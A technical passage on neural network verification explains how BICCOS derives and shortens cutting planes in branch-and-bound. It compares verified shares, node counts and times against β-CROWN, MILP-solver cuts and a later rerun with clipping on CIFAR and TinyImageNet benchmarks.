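Let p1 and p3 be the phase variables of two ReLUs, with 0 for inactive and 1 for active. If the search proves that the property holds whenever both are inactive, it can add the cut p1 + p3 ≥ 1. The cut fixes neither neuron's phase, but it excludes fractional values that a linear relaxation would otherwise allow, such as p1 = p3 = 0.3. It can therefore improve the bound at nodes where the search has split on neither neuron.

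BICCOS derives such cuts from closed nodes, but a raw cut is useless in the rest of the same tree. Suppose the search split on the first ReLU and then, in its inactive branch, on the third. Every node outside the inactive branch has p1 = 1 and already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to drop splits that contributed little to closing the node, then checks that the remaining splits still suffice to close it. If only the third ReLU's split remains, the cut becomes p3 = 1, which fixes that ReLU as active throughout the tree, as a sufficiently tight bound on its input would.

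In the ablation in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, the paper's shortened cuts increased the verified share over β-CROWN on all ten benchmarks, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Another component searches several shallow trees first to collect more cuts. It raised the verified share on two benchmarks, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on four, although the paper says it significantly boosts performance.

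Cuts from a general MILP solver were less useful on large networks. On CIFAR-100, they left the verified share at 59.5% and raised the average time from 15.5 to 19.3 seconds. The networks in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks have 14 to 32 million parameters, and at that size the MILP solver may reach the time limit before it returns any cuts.

Zhou and colleagues later reran β-CROWN and BICCOS and added clipping to both. The table shows β-CROWN alone, then BICCOS, then BICCOS with clipping.

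| Network | Verified | Average nodes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 → 48.5 → 48.5% | 12,621 → 3,623 → 2,074 | 5.3 → 3.9 → 3.1 s |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 → 51.0 → 51.5% | 7,256 → 5,758 → 2,678 | 8.3 → 10.8 → 7.7 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 → 60.5 → 65.5% | 1,536 → 770 → 122 | 8.2 → 8.8 → 8.2 s |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 → 69.0 → 72.0% | 831 → 498 → 118 | 8.7 → 9.7 → 10.5 s |

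On CNN-A-Adv, cuts reduced both nodes and time even though BICCOS verified more images. Cuts removed 50% of the nodes on CIFAR-100 and 40% on TinyImageNet, but the average time rose slightly on both. The few additional queries could explain these increases. Cuts also interfere with batching. α,β-CROWN normally processes all of a query's output comparisons together, but with cuts it handles each one separately, and there are 99 per query on CIFAR-100 and 199 on TinyImageNet.

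In the original BICCOS experiments, cuts reduced the average time on TinyImageNet from 28.9 to 13.9 seconds. In the rerun, β-CROWN alone needed only 8.7 seconds, and the cuts no longer saved time. This may be because ordinary nodes had become faster to process, as they did in Marabou 2.0.
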